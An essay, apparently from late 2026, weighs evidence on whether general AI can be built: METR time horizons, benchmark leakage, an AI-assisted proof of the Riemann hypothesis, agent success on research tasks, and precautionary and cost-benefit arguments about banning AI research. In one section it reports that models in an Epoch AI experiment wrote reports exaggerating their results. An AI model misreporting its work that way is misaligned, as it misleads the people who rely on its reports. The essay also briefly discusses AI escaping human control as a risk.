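A ladder with ten rungs can show how much each move weakens the case that general AI can't be built. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that it can be built and divides the other 50% evenly, with 5% for a barrier at each rung. If machines pass five rungs, the chance that it can't be built drops to 25/75, or a third. After nine rungs, it is 5/55, or about 9%. Someone with good reason to think the top rung is the hardest can give it more than 5%, and her doubts will last longer, but she has to say so before the machines start climbing.

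### Does the money show anything?

By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and long leases, as well as some unrelated items. Spending on this scale does not prove that general AI is possible.

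Investors pay for data centres because they have seen what AI systems can do, and most of what they have seen is public. Treating the spending as further evidence would therefore count the same progress twice. Investors also don't have to believe in general AI, since programs that write software and answer customers could repay them without it. The spending is therefore about as probable with a high barrier to general AI as without one, though it is slightly informative because companies see their own unreleased systems before the public does.

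Dreyfus's paper describes an earlier case, in which five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years. He called the result the most unequivocal failure in AI. The spending was no evidence that the methods would work. Other methods succeeded later, so the failure didn't show that machine translation was impossible either.

Larger budgets affect how much we would learn from a future failure. Suppose we are 69% confident that general AI can be built, and that if it can, a well-funded effort has an even chance of success by 2040. If that effort fails, our confidence should fall to about 53%. If a poorly funded effort with only a 10% chance fails, it should fall only to about 67%. The $3 trillion is weak evidence that general AI can be built, but if that spending doesn't produce it, sceptics will have a better argument than they had in 2010.

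### Why only success can settle it

According to another comment under *AI prediction case study 2*, one can test "never" but not "ever". A single working machine would prove that general AI can be built, but no number of failed attempts could prove that it can't.

Even a correct forecast that general AI will not exist by a certain date would be weak evidence that it cannot be built. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* bases its forecast on what its author sees as slow, moderate improvement between successive language models, and on the need for scientific breakthroughs that could take decades. If the forecast comes true, people who expected general AI in 2045 will have almost no reason to change their minds.

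Sceptics who want stronger evidence than a long wait have to find what makes general AI impossible. Aaronson gave sceptics of quantum computing a similar challenge in *Whether or not God plays dice, I do*, offering $100,000 to anyone who could convince him that large quantum computers are impossible in the physical world. The offer stands for as long as he lives, and he advised applicants to convince most physicists first.

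## What has been seen so far, and is it still true that no method is known?

The worked example about barriers assumed that one family of AI systems had become much better at many kinds of intellectual work. By December 2026 the evidence for this was overwhelming in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and patchier in work that depends on judgement. This evidence is also relevant to the sceptics' oldest premise, that nobody knows a method for producing general AI.

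### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to the models. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), they used 170 tasks in fields such as programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a suspicious file, took a person a few seconds, and the longest took eight hours.

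Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds where it crosses 50%. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. GPT-2, from 2019, completed nothing that took people more than a minute. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over those six years the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

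In January, METR (2026) reported that the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks in even its revised set. It estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model passes almost every task, a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

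Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used longer and harder tasks. They reported on 20 November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The rise from 1 hour to 27 amounts to nearly five doublings in 20 months, although the change of tasks makes this comparison approximate.

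Nathan Witkin, one of the measure's several critics, objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer scores every task, the model never has to work with or against anyone else, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. The objection to the sample affects the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If METR's testers were all three times too slow, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be the same.

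In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that 50% is too low a bar. If b is 1 in the formula, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Marcus also points out that we can't judge from a graph about software whether a model could watch a film nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly. He is right about the graph, because it measures progress in one kind of work, and a general AI would also have to do many other kinds.

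### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides some of that range. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard smooth formula for counting them is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis guarantees that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

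The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter *AI #196*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks. To verify the proof without trusting Claude or Anthropic, a reader needs only to confirm that the statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis and then run the checker.

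Alpöge guided the approach, although he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore does not show that a machine could have chosen this problem and solved it unaided. But mathematicians also work in pairs, and nobody would doubt that a human who contributed as much as Claude did could do mathematics at the highest level.

### Had the machines already seen the answers?

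Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores are poor evidence of general ability, because the answers to many tests have leaked into the models' training text. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults in open-source Python programs. A model has to repair each fault, and it succeeds if the repaired program passes the program's own tests. By early 2026 the best models scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set checked by hand.

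In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and had found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected programs that worked. The auditors also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Of these two faults, leaked answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct programs lower them. The auditors looked only at problems the model had failed, where one would expect to find the broken ones, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. It comes to 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. If no model could pass any of those 82 honestly, the best honest score would be about 84%, so scores of 80% don't by themselves show that anyone cheated.

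Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, is more worrying. This test includes problems from private commercial programs that models are unlikely to have seen. When it came out, the leading models scored only about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the gap.

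A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects leaks of every kind. When one AI system marks another's answers, it tends to favour long answers and those with citations and formatting. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model on a popular public leaderboard and published only the best result. All of this makes a high score weaker evidence of real ability. Landgrebe and Smith accept that it doesn't show that the ability is missing or that general AI is impossible.

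They do, however, predict that machines would fail tests that used fresh material and kept renewing it, because they could not handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) They dated their paper 9 October 2026. Seventeen days later OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

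Neither answer could have leaked into the training material, because nobody had it. A great many papers had wrongly assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, so a system that could only repeat its training material should have gone on assuming it. Lean checks proofs without regard to style, so neither proof could have been accepted for its length or good formatting.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the proofs combine already published techniques. That is probably true of many of the steps, but it is also true of most proofs by human mathematicians. A better reply is that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike the changing environments their argument is about. With that reply they could keep their view of diplomacy or management, but not the prediction, which was about any sequence missing from the training data.

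### Where new material does defeat them

AI models have also done poorly on other tests whose answers had not leaked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI reported in October 2026 on an experiment in which models tried to invent a better method of training AI systems. Researchers had recently found one, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen it. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both wrote reports that exaggerated their results. Two newer models that already knew about the human method did better, as Landgrebe and Smith would expect, but still did not fully solve the problem.

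In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves) two research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, but the results suggest that agents find it easier to run experiments than to decide which experiments to run and what they mean.

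METR got a similar result from a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, people cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so human researchers would have achieved about 4% with the same $10,000. The organiser of the contest thought that around 70% of the models' ideas were usable but that many were not very original.

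It is tempting to say that machines succeed when a computer can check the answer and fail when it can't. But a computer can measure how fast a model trains, so these contests don't fit that rule. The price of each check probably matters too. Lean can reject a bad step in a proof almost at once and for almost nothing, so a machine can afford a huge number of mistakes. A training experiment takes far longer, uses expensive chips and gives a noisy answer, which favours researchers who can guess in advance which ideas are worth trying. (The models in these tests were also several months older than the best ones available in December 2026.)

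Some work cannot be checked by computer. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers judged the tests and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

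A difference in training may explain this weakness. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but it can take years to find out whether a new direction of research was a good choice.

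In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length. It warns that those measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at hard-to-score tasks too, which is compatible with a growing gap if they are improving faster at verifiable ones.

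### How AI does at real research work

Records from inside AI companies avoid some of the problems of tests, because the tasks are ones somebody wanted done and most are too new to have leaked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents finished such tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
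| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures, with the tasks assumed to be typically three and six hours long, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and about 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The true rate could be higher, because researchers probably hand over harder work as their agents improve. But they may not hand over some tasks at all, and those never appear among the failures.

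A horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Most of that difference could come from whose working time is measured. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who already knows the project may need only a tenth as long.

The gap is wider for more reliable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. (He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.) Estimates based on METR's results and a general index of AI ability are 33 and 41 times as long. Even if experts are ten times faster than METR's testers, a gap of three or four times remains, and the messiness of real work is the likeliest reason. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. His figures are a good reason not to read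 METR's horizons as the length of job one could safely give to a machine, but they are not evidence of a barrier, since the success rates at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months.

Some details fit badly with a simple division between checkable and open-ended work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved starting them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Code is usually easier to check than a memo, yet the agents did better at communication. The communication tasks may have been easier, or people may be more forgiving of a mediocre memo than of a program that crashes. OpenAI's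 researchers also complained that agents had poor research judgement and that apparently finished work often contained mistakes.

### Is there now a known method?

If general AI is defined by performance, one can now describe the kind of plausible route to it that Floridi asked for. Engineers train a large neural network to predict text, improve it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and connect it to tools such as a code interpreter or a proof checker. They then let it work for hours or days, often alongside many copies of itself. This procedure produced the systems that write software and that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

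Whether training a neural network counts as a known method for general AI depends on what "known method" means. If it means a design that somebody understands, there is still no known method. Nobody can work out from the training procedure what the finished network will be able to do, so engineers have to train it and see. People can make things without that kind of understanding, as they did with bread and the steam engine.

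The claim that no method is known is false if it means that somebody has shown the known methods to be inadequate. Larson came closest by claiming that machine learning cannot produce hypotheses. But anyone writing a long proof has to guess many intermediate results before knowing whether they are true or useful. A system that found much of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was therefore probably doing something very like what Larson said machine learning couldn't do. Alpöge may have supplied the important guesses, but that would not explain why Claude outpaced him towards the end.

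The last possible meaning of "no method is known" is that no method has succeeded yet. This is true under the definition of general AI used here, if "at least as well as humans" means as well as the people who normally do the work. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take such a person two to four hours, and METR's staff could not use any of the tests that AI designed for them.

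The sceptics' argument once relied on the premise that no method was known, and that premise is now much weaker. In 2015, no known procedure had made one system good at a wide range of intellectual work. Several companies now use such a procedure, and its results improve every few months. Nobody knows whether it will also produce good judgement in work that can't be scored.

### Four views of the same systems

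Some people think that general AI already exists. Huang and Brockman said so in September 2026. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, speculated that some current models have reached a kind of AGI. Her reason was that Claude codes about as well as the company's best software engineers. This is a weak argument by itself, since a chess program also matches the best humans at one thing.

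A better argument starts from Fletcher and Khan's question of whether to compare AI with the best human at each task, an average one, or one picked at random. Hardly anyone could do OpenAI's research tasks, so a person picked at random would score close to zero where the agents score 46%. That person could not prove a theorem in number theory either. By this standard, current systems may well do most intellectual work better than humans. But it is a strange standard for work that takes years of training, such as surgery, where doing better than an untrained person would not make a machine competent.

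A second group expects present methods to reach general AI as companies add computing power and training. Some leaders of the main AI companies seem to belong to it, since Sarma and colleagues say these leaders expect AGI in one to four years. The group's most obvious evidence is the trend in METR's horizons. It can also point to METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's own research, and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months.

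METR acknowledged that its assessment was uncertain, partly because the index it used covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR also said that its view of future obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mostly assisted human researchers instead of doing research by itself.

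A third group thinks that general AI needs new ideas. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, rather than to larger networks. He takes this as support for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits his account quite well, since a network proposed the steps and a rule-based program checked them. But if that combination works, it is a known method. Marcus's argument therefore counts more against the idea that bigger networks are enough than against the idea that engineers already have most of the parts.

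The second and third groups are less distinct than they seem. If AI systems are already speeding up AI research, present methods might help find whatever new ideas are missing. The experiments on training methods are the best reason to doubt that present methods can do this yet. An agent that achieves 2% or 15% of a known human improvement is unlikely to make the next breakthrough by itself, though it may well help a person make it sooner.

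Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. In his test, as Fletcher and Khan explain it, an AI agent passes for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Fletcher and Khan treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a company can announce. They point out that money can depend on the definition. According to leaked documents, Microsoft and OpenAI once tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and their agreement limited what Microsoft could gain from OpenAI's work after AGI arrived. This would have given the two companies opposing incentives over whether to declare AGI.

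Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and calls AGI a fiction that attracts investment because its promises are too vague and too distant to test. That criticism was fair for much of what companies said, including the profit threshold. It does not apply to dated and measurable claims, such as the success rates OpenAI published or the proof that anyone with a computer can check.

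### Which of these disputes are about facts?

Much of the disagreement over whether general AI has arrived would disappear if people said which tasks count and which humans they are comparing the machine with. Clearer definitions would also settle some arguments about how machines learn. Fletcher and Khan cite François Chollet, an AI researcher who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On his view, engineers can produce a high score with enough data and practice, so even a machine that did all the work of a mathematics department might not be very intelligent. Someone who defines intelligence by performance could agree with him on every fact about that machine and still call it general AI.

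| Question | What kind of dispute it is | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does general AI already exist? | Mostly about definitions | Naming the tasks and the people used for comparison |
| Must a general AI learn from as little data as a person? | About definitions | Nothing that a machine could do |
| How much of the recent progress comes from tools and not from larger networks? | About facts | Testing the same models with and without the tools |
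| Is AI speeding up its own development? | About facts | The company records that Anthropic withheld |
| Can present methods produce good judgement in open-ended work? | About facts | Experts judging new research without knowing who or what produced it |

Only the last of these bears directly on whether people can build a general AI with existing methods. Kirgis and colleagues have already tried a small version of the experiment it calls for. If someone repeated it with a few hundred unpublished questions and each year's best models, the rate at which the original researchers accepted the results would be better evidence than another year of rising programming scores.

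## When does an unbuilt technology deserve attention or action?

In early 1939, soon after physicists in America heard that neutrons split uranium, Leo Szilard asked Isidor Rabi to pass a warning to Enrico Fermi. Szilard thought that splitting uranium might release more neutrons, and that these might start a chain reaction someone could use in a bomb, so physicists should keep quiet about it. Fermi responded, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Rabi said that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

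This exchange comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). He recorded the story on tape about 20 years afterwards, so the wording may not be exact. In his account, Rabi disputed only what followed from Fermi's figure. Two people can agree on the probability of a danger and still disagree about whether to act, because the decision also depends on how bad the danger is and what acting would require people to give up.

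Szilard first borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia University for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons after an afternoon's work. The experiment took so little money and time that it would have been worth doing even if the chance of a chain reaction had been 1%. Secrecy was a bigger sacrifice, since physicists rely on each other's papers, and Szilard and Fermi disagreed about it. Fermi went along with the majority, who wanted to hold the results back, but when a French group published, he insisted on publishing too. The head of the department took Fermi's side.

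*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book about the dangers of AI, says Fermi lost the argument about publication, but in Szilard's account Fermi won it that spring. The article does add a sensible limit to Rabi's remark. A 10% chance is not remote, but some possibilities are so remote that nobody should spend time on them, even if they would be deadly.

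### Is speculation a waste of ethical concern?

Nordmann thought that people who debated the ethics of nanotechnology were spending their time on possibilities of that kind. He described a habit he called "if and then". Someone begins with the harmless claim that if we could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Then the speaker drops the "if", and anyone who doubts that research can stop ageing is accused of complicity in murder.

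Another of Nordmann's examples is about paralysed patients who spell out words on a computer through electrodes. In 2002 they could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, at this rate they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to anything like speech. The workshop's date was wrong, but in 2023 a woman who could no longer speak clearly produced 62 words a minute through an implant that decoded her attempts to talk. That is less than half the speed of conversation, but much closer to it than his objection suggested. The workshop's conclusion was therefore roughly correct, even though extrapolating from two points is a weak argument.

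He called ethical concern a scarce resource, and his main worry was that talk of mind-reading machines distracted people from deep-brain stimulation. Doctors already used it to treat tremors and depression, and it can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch.

Nordmann makes the same complaint about a 2006 passage on AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann replies that this amounts to taking anything seriously unless we are sure it is impossible. He compares it to creationists' demand that schools teach creationism because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Nordmann is right that the passage gives no positive evidence for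 intelligent machines. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which takes little effort and requires much less support than passing a law would.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that speculation isn't the problem. If ethicists discussed only what already exists or soon will, scientists would have no ethical guidance about what to pursue next, and ethicists would have to leave out some of their most important work. She thinks people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable. By that standard, an unlikely outcome can deserve more attention than a likely one if much more is at stake.

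Armin Grunwald points out that ethical thinking about technology always relies on uncertain claims about the future. He accepts speculation as long as people examine how well supported it is, but he calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Presumably, people can use it to understand a question but not to decide what a ministry should fund.

Waiting until a technology exists can also make it harder to change. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) discusses this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can most easily change a technology early on, when they know least about its effects, and by the time they understand them, the technology may be too entrenched to change. Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticisms apply to attempts to know the future, but not to exercises in which people argue about which futures are plausible and which they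 want.

By 2026 general AI deserved attention even by Nordmann's standards. He says one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that somebody is already funding research because of it. Several of the world's largest companies openly pay people to build general AI, and their spending affects jobs, electricity supplies and research now, whether or not they succeed. *From Nano to Quantum* recounts that Nordmann and his colleague Arie Rip later called for a "reality check" on promises about technology before anyone debates their ethics. Such a check is difficult to carry out when nobody can give a trustworthy probability.

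### Arguments from mere possibility

One method comes from Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. He defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a practical conclusion from the bare fact that something could happen:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

There is also a positive version, in which B would be a good thing and people should therefore do A.

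Anyone can produce endless arguments of this kind. Almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so could doing nothing. If one such argument could rule out an action, we could never do anything. In practice, people consider only the possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, or only those that suit the view they already hold.

Some mere possibility arguments are nevertheless good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices could turn out to be toxic after years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, because the devices could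 also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

Hansson proposes two tests. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. If so, the original argument fails. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether something just as bad, or just as good, is equally plausible without the action. For example, people have said that governments should fund nanotechnology because it could make desalination cheap. But biotechnology could do so too, and until someone outlines a method, cheap desalination is at best a reason to fund research in general.

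The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger couldn't do any good comparable to saving the visitor's life, and he won't shoot himself by putting the pistol down.

### Should governments restrict general AI or speed it up?

One argument for restriction is that general AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity, so governments should ban research on it. But general AI could also save humanity, perhaps by designing a vaccine in time to stop an engineered virus. If we know only that both could happen, neither is more plausible than the other, and they are equally important. The argument therefore fails the test of alternative effects. It also fails the test of alternative causes, because the virus could wipe out humanity in a world without general AI.

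The possibility that general AI could cure cancer is also not a good enough reason for governments to pay for faster research. The same technology could help a terrorist design a virus, which might kill more people than cancer does. Medical researchers could also cure cancer without general AI, using narrower programs such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.

Narrower versions of both arguments still hold. Suppose testers find that a particular model helps beginners make a dangerous virus, and propose holding it back until its developer fixes the fault. The possibility that some other system might design a vaccine is no reason to release this one. Similarly, a hospital with evidence that a program finds tumours doctors miss has a good reason to use it. Both arguments rely on evidence about a particular system, and neither requires deciding whether people can build a general AI.

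Part of the argument for a ban also holds. A general AI can escape control only if somebody builds one, so a worldwide ban that worked would remove that danger, though an engineered virus could still kill everyone. A ban in one country would not be enough, because people elsewhere could still build the machine.

Hansson designed the tests for people who know only what is possible, and says in a note that they should not use this kind of reasoning against probabilistic information. In one of his examples, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him replies that eggs and milk supposedly can too. His friend then says that about half of smokers die early because of smoking, and the reply no longer works. Likewise, someone who thinks that general AI is more likely to destroy humanity than to save it can break the tie by giving evidence that it is more likely, but not by describing the disaster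 in more detail.

### The precautionary principle

The evidence about general AI is stronger than the warning about the pistol but much less precise than the statistics on smoking. Defenders of the precautionary principle have such cases in mind. Their versions of it usually have three parts:

- **Damage:** something could cause serious harm.
- **Evidence:** there are good enough grounds to take that harm seriously.
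- **Remedy:** some measure would prevent the harm or make it less likely.

When all three are in place, people should adopt the remedy. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the remedy must not be worse than the harm, and that uncertainty alone must not lead to inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments similarly agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

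Many defenders also accept that the greater the harm, the less evidence one needs before acting. This rule would be dangerous by itself. Some conspiracy theorists believe that 5G phone networks will make huge numbers of people ill. The harm they predict is so great that the rule would justify switching off the networks on almost no evidence.

Defenders avoid this result by applying the de minimis threshold first. The evidence must reach a fixed minimum, however large the possible harm, before people may lower their standards because the harm is great. Fears about 5G do not meet this minimum because they have no credible scientific basis. Concerns about cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space might meet it, since scientists understand several ways this could disturb rainfall. If so, even limited evidence of a catastrophe would be a reason not to go ahead.

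The long record of AI systems taking over more kinds of intellectual work supports the claim that people can build a general AI. Justifying precautions also requires reasons to think that people will build one and that it might do serious damage.

The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson think that doubts about a model should make precautions more necessary, because if the model is unreliable, things might also turn out worse than it predicts. Suppose a model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but there is only an even chance that the model is reliable. Multiplying the two gives 9%, which makes precautions seem less necessary. One reply to Carter and Peterson is that multiplying is correct as long as the outcome is already the worst realistic one.

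Neither position seems quite right. Multiplying by a half assumes that the ice sheet is certain to be safe if the model is bad. What one actually needs is a second estimate, x, of the probability of collapse if the model is no good:

probability of collapse = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × x

Suppose a model gives an event an 18% probability, and we think the model has a 50% chance of being sound. Our overall estimate should be 11% if we would have said 4% without the model, and 29% if we would have said 40%. Doubts about a model should therefore move us towards what we would have believed without it, which may be higher or lower than the model's figure. Similarly, someone who distrusts a forecast that general AI will arrive by 2028 should return to their earlier estimate rather than treat the probability as zero.

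### Pascal's mugging

Applying the threshold first also deals with a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill 10²⁰ people in another universe. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at 1 in 10¹⁵. The expected number of deaths if you refuse is then 100,000, so if you decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes, you should pay. If you still hesitate, he can add zeros to the number of victims, which means that anyone who can invent a large enough threat can control what you do.

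The stranger offers no mechanism, precedent or independent evidence, so his threat does not reach the de minimis threshold, and the number of victims does not affect the decision. If people instead started with the rule that greater harm requires less evidence, he could lower that requirement as far as he liked by naming more victims.

Hansson's test of alternative effects gives another reason to refuse the stranger, because for all you know, he will kill those people only if you pay. Some philosophers also argue that the probability of such a story should fall at least as fast as its stakes rise, so the stranger gains nothing by threatening more people.

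People sometimes call worrying about general AI a case of Pascal's mugging. That criticism is fair if the only support for the worry is that nobody has proved it wrong, but not if there is evidence for a probability of 5%. It would not have been fair to Rabi's imaginary patient with pneumonia either.

### What is wrong with thresholds

Roache objected to a version of the precautionary principle that counts only credible threats, because this threshold excludes some dangers that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would include. Such an analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough.

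A sharp threshold also makes tiny differences matter too much. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a danger just below it gets no response, but a little more evidence can justify an expensive one. Defenders answer that the threshold may be vague as long as there are clear cases on both sides. This is reasonable, but it does not help with cases near the threshold.

The result of applying a probability threshold can also depend on how one divides up the danger. Suppose a general AI could cause a disaster in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.3%, and no two can happen together. The total probability is 3%, but someone who ignores probabilities below 1% and considers the ten one at a time would ignore them all. Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if each flight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing and everyone ignored it, there would be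 about ten crashes a day.

The best solution is to apply the threshold to the total probability of the harm, across all the ways it could happen and all the times people take the risk. This solution is incomplete because nobody has a rule for how much to include in the total. If the total includes every danger that humanity will ever face, hardly any risk is small enough to ignore.

### A cheap measure and a costly ban

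When people do have usable probabilities, they can compare costs and benefits directly. The answer can depend heavily on the policy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a general AI that arrived without preparation would do $10 trillion of damage on average. A programme to test AI systems would cost $1 billion and prevent 1% of that damage, or $100 billion. A worldwide ban on the research would prevent 80% of it, or $8 trillion, but would cost $1 trillion in useful products that the research would have produced even without leading to general AI.

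Whether general AI deserves attention or action now depends on how likely it is to be built in, say, the next 20 years if nobody bans it, because a machine that is possible but never built causes no damage.

| Credence that general AI will arrive | Expected saving from testing (cost: $1 billion) | Expected saving from a ban (cost: $1 trillion) | Worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $8 billion | Neither |
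| 5% | $5 billion | $400 billion | Testing only |
| 50% | $50 billion | $4 trillion | Either one |

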